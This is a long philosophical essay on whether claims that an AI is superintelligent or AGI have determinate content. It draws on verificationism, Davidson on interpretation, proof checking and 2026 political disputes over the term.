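# Whether claims about superintelligence have determinate content, and how to give them some

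## What is claimed when an AI is called superintelligent?

Superintelligence is the usual name for a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system with roughly human breadth and level of cognitive ability, though people define it in several competing ways. Company executives promise both, forecasters predict when they will arrive, and some legislators want to ban superintelligence outright. Critics reply that the terms mean nothing anyone could check. Whether they are right depends on what people claim when they use the terms.

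In the essay *Superintelligence*, Nerlich (2024) traced the word through the Oxford English Dictionary to 1822, when it referred to God. By about 1876 it could also mean unusually great intelligence in a person. The earliest English news story she found that used it, from 1977, was about a science fiction novel in which a journalist secretly steers world events with the help of a self-aware machine. News coverage rose a little around 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, and then very steeply from about 2022, probably because of ChatGPT. In September 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away.

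### Four definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He used this definition to argue that, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

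Bostrom's best-known definition of superintelligence, which Nerlich quotes, dates from a 1998 paper. It describes an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. His 2014 book defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" how well humans perform at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". The later definition compares the intellect with "humans" rather than "the best human brains", which could matter a good deal to anyone trying to apply it.

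In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defined three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human "as the most intelligent human is beyond a mouse". Chalmers introduced the mouse with the word "say", so it is one possible example of the distance. He also stipulated that only behavior counts for his argument. A machine that produced superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

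OpenAI's charter, as quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is paid work, so a system that did most jobs better than people but wrote mediocre poetry could qualify. It would not qualify as Good's ultraintelligent machine, which has to outperform everyone at everything.

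### Three specimen claims

People mostly use words like "superintelligent" to make predictions, prohibit things or reassure others. A definition that is good enough for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

Forecasts like "superintelligence will exist by 2030" have a long history. Chalmers lists several: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, the novelist Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. We can tell that Good's forecast failed without analyzing its wording, because no machine in 2000 came close to satisfying any reading of it. Loose wording becomes a problem once machines satisfy some readings of a forecast but not others.

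The rule "no one may build superintelligence" has a close counterpart in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also forbid any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors, and engineers who want to stay within the law, need a more precise account of which systems count than forecasters do. The bill also sets a lower bar than Good, Bostrom or Chalmers did, since it would ban a system that merely matches people.

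The safety claim is "this superintelligent system is safe", which a developer might say about a particular machine to a regulator or to the public. The developer would be asserting both that the machine is superintelligent and that it is safe, and the second assertion depends on the first. If "superintelligent" leaves open what the machine can do, nobody can work out which dangers "safe" has to rule out.

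### Determinate content, and four ways to lack it

A claim has determinate content to the extent that its meaning, together with the facts, settles whether it is true. "Julius Caesar had an even number of teeth when he died" has determinate content, even though probably nobody will ever find out whether it is true. Determinacy comes in degrees, because a claim can be clearly true in some circumstances, clearly false in others and unsettled in the rest.

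Claims fall short of this standard in four ways, and people who complain that "superintelligence" is meaningless often have different ones in mind.

Some claims have no content at all. Suppose a shop claims that its bracelet "raises your vibration". The seller doesn't mean that anything oscillates, and no theory or settled practice connects the phrase to any other feature of the wearer, so no fact could make the claim true or false. The claim can't be made more precise, because it has no rough meaning to start from. The seller can either give the phrase a meaning, which amounts to making a new claim, or stop using it.

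An ambiguous claim has more than one meaning. "The flat is on the first floor" means that it is at street level in New York, but one flight up in London. Each reading is easy to check once we know which one the speaker meant, and two people arguing about the flat may find that they never disagreed.

Vagueness is a different problem, as the word "bald" shows. It has one meaning, which plainly applies to some men and plainly doesn't apply to others, but in borderline cases even an exact count of hairs would not settle the question. People usually tolerate this. When they can't, they draw a line for the purpose at hand, as legislatures do when they set the age of adulthood. Any such line is partly arbitrary, and the best age for driving may not be the best age for voting.

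Finally, a claim can lack a parameter, meaning something the speaker has to specify before the claim can be true or false. "This ladder is long enough" has a single meaning, but it is neither true nor false until we know what the ladder has to reach. Often the setting makes this clear, as when the speaker is standing under a blocked gutter. If it doesn't, the speaker has to say what the ladder must reach, because measuring the ladder more precisely won't settle whether the claim is true.

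These faults look much alike, since any of them can leave listeners unable to say whether a claim is true, so it is easy to choose the wrong remedy. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Giving a number where Good had only "far" does not make the claim less vague, because a multiple needs a scale with a zero and a unit, and Wang gives none for smartness. Nobody could say how the claim would differ if he had written 900 or 1,100. His underlying worry, that people could not keep control of a machine far more capable than they are, doesn't depend on the number.

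The four definitions have several of these faults at once. "Far surpass", "much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" are vague in the same way as "bald". A pocket calculator clearly doesn't qualify, and a machine that outdid every scientist, negotiator and novelist by a wide margin clearly would. Some cases in between are unclear, but anyone who needs a cutoff can choose one.

The missing parameters are probably the larger problem. Bostrom's two wordings suggest different answers about which humans the machine has to beat, and neither specifies whether those humans work alone or in teams, or whether they may use software. A machine might beat any mathematician working alone for an afternoon but lose to a department working for a year. Cost is also unspecified, so a system that does better work than a lawyer at a thousand times the fee may or may not "outperform" the lawyer in the sense of OpenAI's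 charter. The "most" in the charter's "most economically valuable work" could mean most occupations, most hours worked or most wages paid, and the same machine could qualify under one reading and not another.

The most serious charge against claims about superintelligence is that they have no content at all, and it applies chiefly to the word "intelligence". Chalmers's argument assumes that intelligence exists and can be used to compare systems, and he conceded that otherwise the idea of AI++ "does not even make sense". The mouse comparison requires more than a ranking, because saying that one gap is at least as large as another means comparing distances, which an ordering from less to more intelligent does not provide. Chalmers adopted his assumption about intelligence for simplicity and later restated his argument without it, in terms of particular capacities that tend to rise together.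 Good's definition and OpenAI's are less vulnerable to the charge, since both compare performance at activities and need no single quantity behind it.

### The dispute over the words in 2026

On September 22, 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and that all United States documents would from then on use "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). Walker pointed out that the term already referred to intelligence beyond human capabilities, and found it unclear whether Trump meant to invoke that idea. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, likewise called the new name "an existing term of art". Trump ran a poll on his social network in which 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump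 orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

A week after the speech he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts. The order uses federal law's existing definition of AI: a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments.

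That definition is much more determinate than Bostrom's, and it covers spam filters. If the three specimen claims use it, the forecast came true decades ago, the rule would outlaw the software that recommends films, and the safety claim is true of many harmless programs but doesn't address the machines that worry people. The order therefore gives "super intelligence" a fairly clear meaning, but it applies the term to a different subject, which leaves the word ambiguous in American English. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey warned companies that they would have to manage two vocabularies, which may refer to the same systems in some legal settings and different ones in others.

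The older sense also remained in political use. The day after Trump's speech, Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reported on a campaign to prohibit superintelligence, the name the president had just given to all AI. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promised that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached, or come close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". This removes the ambiguity but brings back the other faults, since Lieu did not say where the bar is or how close a model must come to it. The president's order gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal definition, a period that ended on November 28. The definition Giella reported on December 6 was still the borrowed one. She also found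 agencies mixing the terms. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

Executives were also stretching the term "AGI" at about the same time. Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that OpenAI suggested AGI might have arrived, or be imminent, with the release of its model Astra on September 3. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came years earlier, with the first large language models. He treats a system's generality as separate from its level of ability, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the early language models were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, thinks today's systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent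 system would learn far more from far less reading. The two men may not disagree about the facts of any machine, since Agüera y Arcas is talking about the range of things a system can do and Bach about how efficiently it learns. Rival measurable definitions of AGI exist, but people making announcements can choose among them.

Critics think people use this vocabulary because it allows this freedom. Hanna and Bender call AGI a "vague signifier" meant to evoke awesome power, as "AI" did before marketers overused it. They think the definitions vary to suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, applies the same complaint to the term "artificial intelligence", which the computer scientist John McCarthy chose in 1955 when he and three colleagues sought money for a summer workshop. He chose it largely to set the project apart from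 cybernetics, then the dominant approach. Sinha also cites another of the four, Marvin Minsky, who later called "intelligence" a "suitcase word" because people pack many unrelated mental processes into it.

The critics have a strong case about motive, but claims made for marketing can still have content. "Low fat" is a marketing phrase, and a laboratory can test it. A suitcase word has too many meanings rather than none, and someone can separate them. Hanna and Bender themselves report that a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could largely check that, although the result probably wouldn't tell anyone much about intelligence.

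## Is talk of superintelligence meaningless if nobody can verify it?

An accountant can check a profit figure, but nobody has an agreed test for superintelligence itself, and some people conclude that the word is meaningless. The reasoning behind this is much older than the argument about AI. In the 1920s and 1930s the logical positivists, a group of philosophers centered on Vienna, used it to attack traditional metaphysics. Applied to machines, it runs as follows:

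1. Unless a sentence is true or false by definition, it is meaningful only if some possible observation would bear on whether it is true.
2. No possible observation would bear on whether a machine is superintelligent.
3. So "this machine is superintelligent" is meaningless, along with any forecast, ban or safety claim that relies on it.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 2 sounds odd because people test AI systems all the time, but a critic can defend it by pointing to how people treat the results. If a system passes a hard exam, someone replies that passing exams isn't real intelligence, and if it fails, someone else replies that the testers used it badly or that the next version will pass. If no result ever counts, the tests aren't evidence about superintelligence.

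### Which critics argue from testing?

The critics who come closest to this argument do not draw its conclusion. Brooks (2017), a roboticist, imagined handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton would not know how it worked or what its limits were, so he might guess that it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks people are in the same position when they imagine AI far beyond today's, and that what they say about it is "no longer falsifiable". But he is objecting to claims of unlimited power, and he also says that AGI is of course possible in principle, which he could hardly think if the term were meaningless.

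Adams (2026) makes the point about testing more directly in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay for the investment firm Pebblebed. He argues that no concept in mathematics or computer science lets anyone prove theorems about intelligence or test whether a system has it. He concludes that fears of an AI catastrophe are "not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures". This is a claim about how much evidence a policy needs, which is weaker than claiming that the fears have no content.

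The psychologist Steven Pinker called the concept of general intelligence "meaningless" in an exchange published by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). He found most accounts of AGI either mystical or circular, because "smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained. A month later, in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he explained that he was denying that anything physically realizable fits the description of superintelligence, just as nothing fits the description of Superman, rather than quibbling about the meaning of a word. Anyone can define superintelligence, he wrote, "And you could even recognize it if you ever saw it". This is a serious objection, but in making it Pinker gives up premise 2, since a person who would recognize a thing on sight knows what observations would reveal it.

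Several other critics think that the word describes something unreal. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who compared general intelligence to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Chemists abandoned phlogiston because the theory failed, and a theory can't fail unless it means something. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) writes that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and readers can't follow that claim without understanding the word.

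A third complaint is that the words are imprecise. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, writing in 2026, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas, and points out that some serious people think it has arrived while others expect to wait a decade or more. She considers "superintelligence" fuzzy too, but still useful for pointing toward AI far more capable than today's. Kevin Kelly, on his site The Technium, calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has more than one dimension. Sinha thinks AI is what Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept, whose instances overlap without sharing one essential feature. Sinha says the same of privacy, which laws still regulate.

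### What the verificationists asked for

The Vienna philosopher Moritz Schlick gave the best-known statement of the principle in *Meaning and verification* (1936): "The meaning of a proposition is the method of its verification." He thought that understanding a sentence means knowing which circumstances would make it true and which would make it false. He required only that people could verify the sentence, not that anyone had. A claim about the future, he said, can be verified by waiting for the event.

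Schlick distinguished two senses of "could". Empirical possibility covers whatever the laws of nature allow, but he held that only logical possibility matters for meaning. People learn by experiment what nature allows, and they must know what a sentence means before they can test it. They know what it means because speakers have laid down rules for using its words.

Alexandr Wang's phrase "1000x smarter" is like Schlick's example of a missing rule. A friend asks Schlick to take him to a country where the sky is three times as blue as in England. English has no rule for multiplying a color, so the request means nothing as it stands. But the friend can give it a meaning by naming the physical conditions he has in mind, and then Schlick can look for such a country.

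The English philosopher A. J. Ayer popularized these ideas in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). *Verificationism* (2011), a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, covers his attempts to make them exact. Ayer's example of a claim that people could check in principle, though not in practice, was that there are mountains on the far side of the moon. No rocket could yet take anyone there, but he knew what an observer would look for. A Soviet probe photographed the far side in 1959. He contrasted this claim with a metaphysical sentence, "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress", because he could not conceive of any observation that would help to settle whether it was true.

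Ayer also had to decide how conclusive the observations must be. The strictest view, conclusive verification, counts a sentence as meaningful only if some finite set of observations would prove it. This excludes too much, since no number of poisonings proves that arsenic is always poisonous. Requiring conclusive disproof instead would exclude "there is a red swan", because no number of white swans disproves it. Even if either proof or disproof is enough, "every liquid has a boiling point" still fails, and so do claims about electrons, which nobody observes directly. Ayer therefore adopted weak verification, which requires only that some observation would be relevant to whether the sentence is true.

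"Some machine will be superintelligent by the end of 2030" fails the conclusive standard. The number of possible cognitive tasks is endless, so no list of tasks on which a machine beat people would prove that it exceeds them in virtually all domains. A single loss wouldn't disprove the claim either, because "virtually" allows exceptions. Claims about the boiling point of liquids fail for much the same reason, which suggests that the standard is at fault.

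The forecast easily passes the weak standard. If every machine in 2030 is still worse at bookkeeping than ordinary bookkeepers, that counts heavily against the forecast. Aaronson described a case that would count in its favor: an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, each able to work with thousands of copies of themselves, and suggested that anyone would call the result superintelligent.

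Pinker objected that Einstein gave poor advice on world affairs, and that a faster Einstein would give the same advice sooner. He added that experiments would take as long as ever, so science would not speed up a thousandfold. These are reasonable doubts about whether Aaronson's machine would count as superintelligent. But Pinker supports them with facts about what the machine would and wouldn't achieve, so he treats such facts as relevant to the question, and weak verification requires only that relevance. People might struggle to recognize abilities far above their own, but that seems more like a practical obstacle, such as Ayer's lack of a rocket to see the far side of the moon, than like the impossibility in principle of verifying claims about the Absolute.

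Some critics seem to want something stronger, a standard procedure for applying the word. This is closer to operationalism, the view of the physicist P. W. Bridgman. The encyclopedia article *Verifiability Principle* explains that, for Bridgman, a term's meaning is the set of operations people perform to apply it, such as laying a measuring rod along something to find its length. Adams's complaint that nobody can test for intelligence is of this sort. But there can be evidence for and against a sentence even if one of its words lacks a standard test. For example, no standard test identifies good teachers, but parents still have evidence about who is one.

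### How the criterion collapsed

Premise 2 is therefore false as the positivists would have understood it. Premise 1 is doubtful too, because nobody managed to explain what "bear on" means without making every sentence count as meaningful.

Ayer first defined a sentence as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises don't entail by themselves. The idea is that a meaningful sentence should change what we expect to see. Isaiah Berlin saw that this definition fails because Ayer put no limits on the other premises. Take the sentence "the Absolute is lazy" and add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red". Together they entail "this is red", which the added premise doesn't entail alone. So "the Absolute is lazy" counts as meaningful, and the same method works for any other sentence.

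Ayer's second edition, in 1946, restricted the premises by means of two definitions:

- A statement is **directly verifiable** if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they don't entail alone.
- A statement is **indirectly verifiable** if together with other premises it entails an observation statement that they don't entail alone, and each of those premises is true by definition, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable.

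A sentence was now meaningful if it was verifiable in either way. This disqualified Berlin's premise, which is none of the permitted kinds.

The logician Alonzo Church broke the new version in a short review in 1949. His method was to build a permitted premise for any sentence S. He took three observation statements, O1, O2 and O3, none of which entails another, and combined them with S like this:

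(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

Let S be the shop's empty claim that its bracelet raises your vibration. Let O1 be "the kettle is boiling", O2 "the cat is asleep" and O3 "it is raining". Church's formula then becomes "Either the kettle is not boiling and the cat is asleep, or it is raining and the bracelet does not raise your vibration."

First, "the kettle is boiling" rules out the first half of the combined sentence, so the second half must be true, which means it is raining. A boiling kettle doesn't entail rain on its own, so the combined sentence is directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise.

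Next, we add "the bracelet raises your vibration" to the combined sentence. This rules out the second half, so the first half must be true, and the cat is asleep. The combined sentence alone doesn't entail that the cat is asleep, since the second half could be what makes it true. So the claim about the bracelet, together with a permitted premise, entails an observation statement that the premise alone does not. The claim is therefore indirectly verifiable, and meaningful by Ayer's criterion.

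The last step fails in one case, when "it is raining and the bracelet does not raise your vibration" already entails that the cat is asleep. But rain alone doesn't entail that, so the denial of the claim about the bracelet would then be directly verifiable. So Church showed only that, for any sentence, either it or its denial passes Ayer's test. This hardly helps Ayer, because if a sentence is nonsense, so is its denial.

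Ayer couldn't defend his criterion by excluding nonsense from "either/or" sentences, because he needed the criterion to identify the nonsense. It may well be right that nonsense doesn't belong in such sentences, on the grounds that logic applies only to things that can be true or false.

Carl Hempel surveyed these attempts in *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950) and added a simpler objection. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails "this is red", so it passes Ayer's test and must be true or false. Suppose the thing is red. If the whole sentence is true, the Absolute is lazy. If the whole sentence is false, it is false that the Absolute is lazy. Either way, "the Absolute is lazy" is true or false, and therefore meaningful. Philosophers went on repairing the criterion for decades, as in Crispin Wright's 1989 paper on it, subtitled *Another Puncture, Another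 Patch*.

Even a successfully repaired verification principle would not show that talk of superintelligence is meaningless. The positivists wanted claims about electrons to be meaningful, and a criterion loose enough to allow those would surely allow claims about a machine whose work people can watch. Treating the principle as a definition of "meaningful", as Ayer did by 1946, does not help either, because a critic who calls a claim meaningless is then only repeating that it is unverifiable.

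### Testing a sentence on its own

Hempel drew the broader lesson from these failures that a statement's meaning depends on its connections to the rest of the language as well as its links to observations. W. V. Quine went further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), arguing that we test statements about the world against experience in groups. For example, when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they supposed there was another unseen planet but found nothing, and eventually they had to replace Newton's theory. In both cases, astronomers couldn't tell from the orbit alone which of their beliefs was wrong.

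Claims about machines are like this. "This system knows contract law better than any lawyer" implies a high exam score only if the system performed as well as it could, its training data did not include the answers, and the examiners could recognize a good answer. When it scores badly, any of these assumptions could be false. So people who explain away a failed test aren't necessarily talking nonsense, which weakens the defense of premise 2. Whether they are reasonable depends on whether anyone can check their explanation separately, as astronomers did when they pointed a telescope at where Neptune should be.

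Friedrich Waismann, who had published an early version of the verification principle, found another reason why observation never finally settles whether a claim is true. In *Verifiability* (1945) he asked whether we would still call an animal a cat if it grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had plainly died. Our rules for the word don't cover such cases, because nobody expected them. He called this open texture. It differs from vagueness, which we can reduce by drawing a line through the unclear cases we know about. However carefully we define "gold", someone might find a metal that passes every test for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation, and we would have to decide what to call it.

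The term "AGI" has already run into a case that its definitions didn't anticipate. As Toner explains, the differences between those definitions once seemed unlikely to matter, because people could imagine AI advancing smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimp and then a human. A system that reached human level would satisfy all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, developers built systems that are very good at some things and poor at others, so a system could meet some definitions and not others. The same could happen to any definition of superintelligence written today, so we should expect revisions. But "cat" and "gold" are open to the same kind of surprise, and nobody calls those words meaningless.

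### What survives of the demand

It is still worth asking what difference a claim makes, even though the criterion failed. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, asked this in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), long before the positivists. His maxim was that we get clear about a concept by working out what practical effects we think its object has, because our idea of those effects is the whole of our idea of the object. To call something hard, for example, is to expect that most other things won't scratch it.

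At first Peirce thought that if a diamond burned up before anything had ever pressed on it, it made no real difference whether we called it hard or soft. He later held that what matters is what *would* have happened if something had pressed on it. This later view suits machines better, because calling a system superintelligent is a claim about what it would do, even if the company that built it never switches it on. Peirce's maxim can also end some arguments. If two people agree about everything a machine would do, with what resources and against which opponents, but still dispute whether it is "really" superintelligent, their dispute is probably not about facts.

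Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher, argued that if someone understands a sentence, the understanding must show in how they use it, including what they accept as grounds for asserting it. In *Truth* (1959) he considered a man called Jones, now dead, who never faced danger. Dummett doubted that "Jones was brave" had to be either true or false, since nothing anyone could ever discover might settle it. His view gives a reason to doubt that there is a fact about whether Caesar died with an even number of teeth, though a defender can answer that people show they understand the claim by counting teeth in mouths they can examine. Forecasts about machines are an easier case than Jones, because people can test the machine if it arrives.

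A speaker who promises superintelligence but can't say what they would accept as a sign of it fails Dummett's demand. The online essay *This Territory Does Not Exist* goes further and argues for the old conclusion that beliefs which don't constrain our expectations are meaningless. A more modest rule is enough here: people who make a claim should say what would count for and against it. Someone can break this rule and still be using a meaningful word.

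The rule also applies to skeptics. Häggström (2017) accused two critics of holding the hypothesis of a future superintelligence and its rival to different standards, so that one side had to prove its case and the other could win by default. The charge of meaninglessness can't favor one side in this way, because if "someone will build superintelligence" had no content, "nobody will build it" would have none either. Nor could Newport be right that today's companies are unable to build it.

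People who follow the rule soon find what is missing from the usual claims. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formalizes the claim that a system A has general intelligence as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a family of tasks, μ is a distribution over how likely each task is to come up, Π is a measure of performance, and B is a budget of computing power, time and other resources. One measure of generality is the system's average performance on tasks drawn from μ.

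The choice of μ, the mix of tasks, can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system scores 0.95 out of 1 at translating documents and 0.40 at planning building work, and the pass mark is 0.80. If nine tasks in ten are translations, it averages 0.895 and passes. If nine in ten are building plans, the same system averages 0.455 and fails. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI that leave out such details are "not false but undefined".

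On Majumdar's account, nobody can test the claim because the speaker hasn't finished making it, whereas the positivists thought that a claim had no meaning because nobody could test it. Testing can begin once the speaker supplies the tasks, the measure and the budget. Majumdar also proves that, even then, no computer program could certify all and only the systems that satisfy such a definition. But a claim can be determinate even when no general method exists for checking claims of its kind. For example, every program either eventually stops running or doesn't, although Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which for every program.

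The way people already use "superintelligent" limits how a speaker can fill the gaps in an unfinished claim about superintelligence. This makes superintelligence different from the bracelet. A strict follower of Schlick might answer that an unfinished claim is meaningless, as Schlick said about the sky that was three times as blue, but that answer puts superintelligence and the bracelet in the same class.

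Some claims are therefore true on every reasonable choice of humans, tasks, margin and budget, or false on all of them, as Good's forecast was. This isn't the case for the bracelet, because there are no reasonable choices to go through. The answer does vary with the choice for a machine that beats the best mathematicians but can't run a small office, so anyone who wants to call that machine superintelligent has to say which choice they are making.

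## Could people tell that a machine had surpassed them?

A critic can accept that some possible observation would bear on whether a machine is superintelligent, and still doubt that humans could make that observation. Examiners can tell when a student is slightly better than they are. But the further a machine surpassed its examiners, the less of its work they would understand, until they could no longer tell brilliant work from nonsense. Claims about such a machine would then have no content for us.

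This worry doesn't apply to every kind of superiority, since people could read the work of Aaronson's accelerated Einstein at their own pace. In *Satori Before Singularity*, Shanahan (2012) considers a machine that nobody could produce merely by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. He cites Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand him, because understanding depends on a shared way of life. He suggests the machine would be far more inscrutable than the lion. He also discusses the philosopher Colin McGinn's view that human minds can't form the concepts that would explain how brains produce consciousness. If McGinn is right, a better mind could know something that people could never understand.

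### Davidson on minds that nobody could interpret

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argued against the idea that different cultures or periods might think in concepts so different that nobody could translate between them. His argument bears on any mind supposed to be beyond our understanding, though he was not writing about machines.

Suppose explorers hear creatures making noises that no one can translate. Whatever suggests that the noises can't be translated also suggests that they aren't speech. Davidson thought that this was right, but that it needed an argument, because otherwise he would just be making "translatable by us" part of the definition of a language. His argument goes roughly as follows:

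1. To treat a creature as speaking, we have to credit it with detailed beliefs and intentions, and we can hardly do that without translating what it says.
2. Someone who thinks that an untranslatable language is possible must therefore explain, without mentioning translation, what would make it a language. The usual answer is that its sentences fit experience, or fit the facts.
3. Sentences that fit all the evidence there could ever be are simply true. So the untranslatable language would have to be one whose sentences are largely true.
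4. But we don't understand what "true" means for a language apart from translation. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for German, stated in English, to imply such things as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", and the second half of that sentence is a translation.

Davidson concluded that nobody can make sense of the idea of a language that is largely true but wholly untranslatable. If he is right, and a machine printed endless symbols that no one could connect with anything, people would have no grounds for calling its activity thought, and no more reason to believe it was a genius than to believe it was broken.

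One reply is that people might understand such a machine through intermediaries. They could understand one machine, which could understand a more advanced one, and so on up to a machine that no human could understand directly. Davidson considered a similar case in which English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. If the Saturnian told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated that statement correctly. This objection is less convincing for machines, because people could ask the intermediate machine to predict what the advanced one will do next and check the prediction.

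### Total and partial failure

The argument so far concerns total failure of interpretation. Davidson thought that people can make sense of local failures because they understand so much else. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch and calls it a yawl, you probably conclude that he uses the word differently, since you both agree about boats in general.

A machine that talks sensibly about contracts and the weather, and then produces a proof nobody can follow, is more like the friend than like the explorers' creatures. The parts people understand give them grounds for treating it as a thinker, and they can say which part they don't understand. So Davidson's argument doesn't help the critic much, because it implies that anything we have reason to regard as a thinker is mostly intelligible to us, and the critic's objection depends on a machine that isn't.

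Davidson went further and argued that even a partial failure of translation couldn't show that others had radically different concepts, because no evidence forces us to say that they differ from us in concepts rather than in opinions. But claims about superintelligence are usually about doing things better than people, and a machine could do that with familiar concepts.

Thomas Nagel objected to the whole approach in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined a world in which nobody's understanding developed past a nine-year-old's. No one there could grasp James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, but the equations would still be true. Nagel thought other beings could understand things we can't, just as we understand things those people can't. This seems right, and it means a claim about a mind beyond our understanding could be true even if we could never confirm it.

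Nagel's example also suggests how people might recognize such a mind. Real nine-year-olds know that adults can do things they can't, usually from seeing the results rather than following an adult's reasoning. The radio works after an adult repairs it, or the child loses every game of checkers. The child has to understand what the adult is trying to do, but not how the adult does it.

### Checking an answer and finding one

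People can often check an answer they could not have found. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee trying to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. There are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a much faster method. But checking a proposed list of 300 names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do almost instantly.

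Similarly, a mathematical proof may take decades to find, but once someone has written it out in full detail, a program such as Lean can check each step against fixed rules. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that in 2022 his "dream task" for AI was to fill in the details of his own informal proofs and verify them. He had not imagined that within five years AI would be finding the proofs.

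Checking a proof doesn't require much insight into it. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) recounts how Fortnow, as a graduate student in 1985, spent many hours on a difficult manuscript until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He had good reason to think that the theorem was true and that its author had done something impressive, but he didn't see why the proof worked.

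Nobody has proved that checking answers is easier than finding them in general. Whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly is the P versus NP question, which is still open. Some answers are also hard to check. If a machine reported that no group of 300 mutual friends existed, people would have no list of names to inspect, and nobody knows a short way to confirm such a report in every case. A claim that a chess move is the best one available is similarly hard to check, but people can at least see who wins the game.

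### Ranking players above every human

Chess players use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the formula for A's expected score is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. If A's rating is 400 points higher than B's, the exponent is −1, so E = 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. After each game, a player who scores more than expected gains rating points, and one who scores less loses them.

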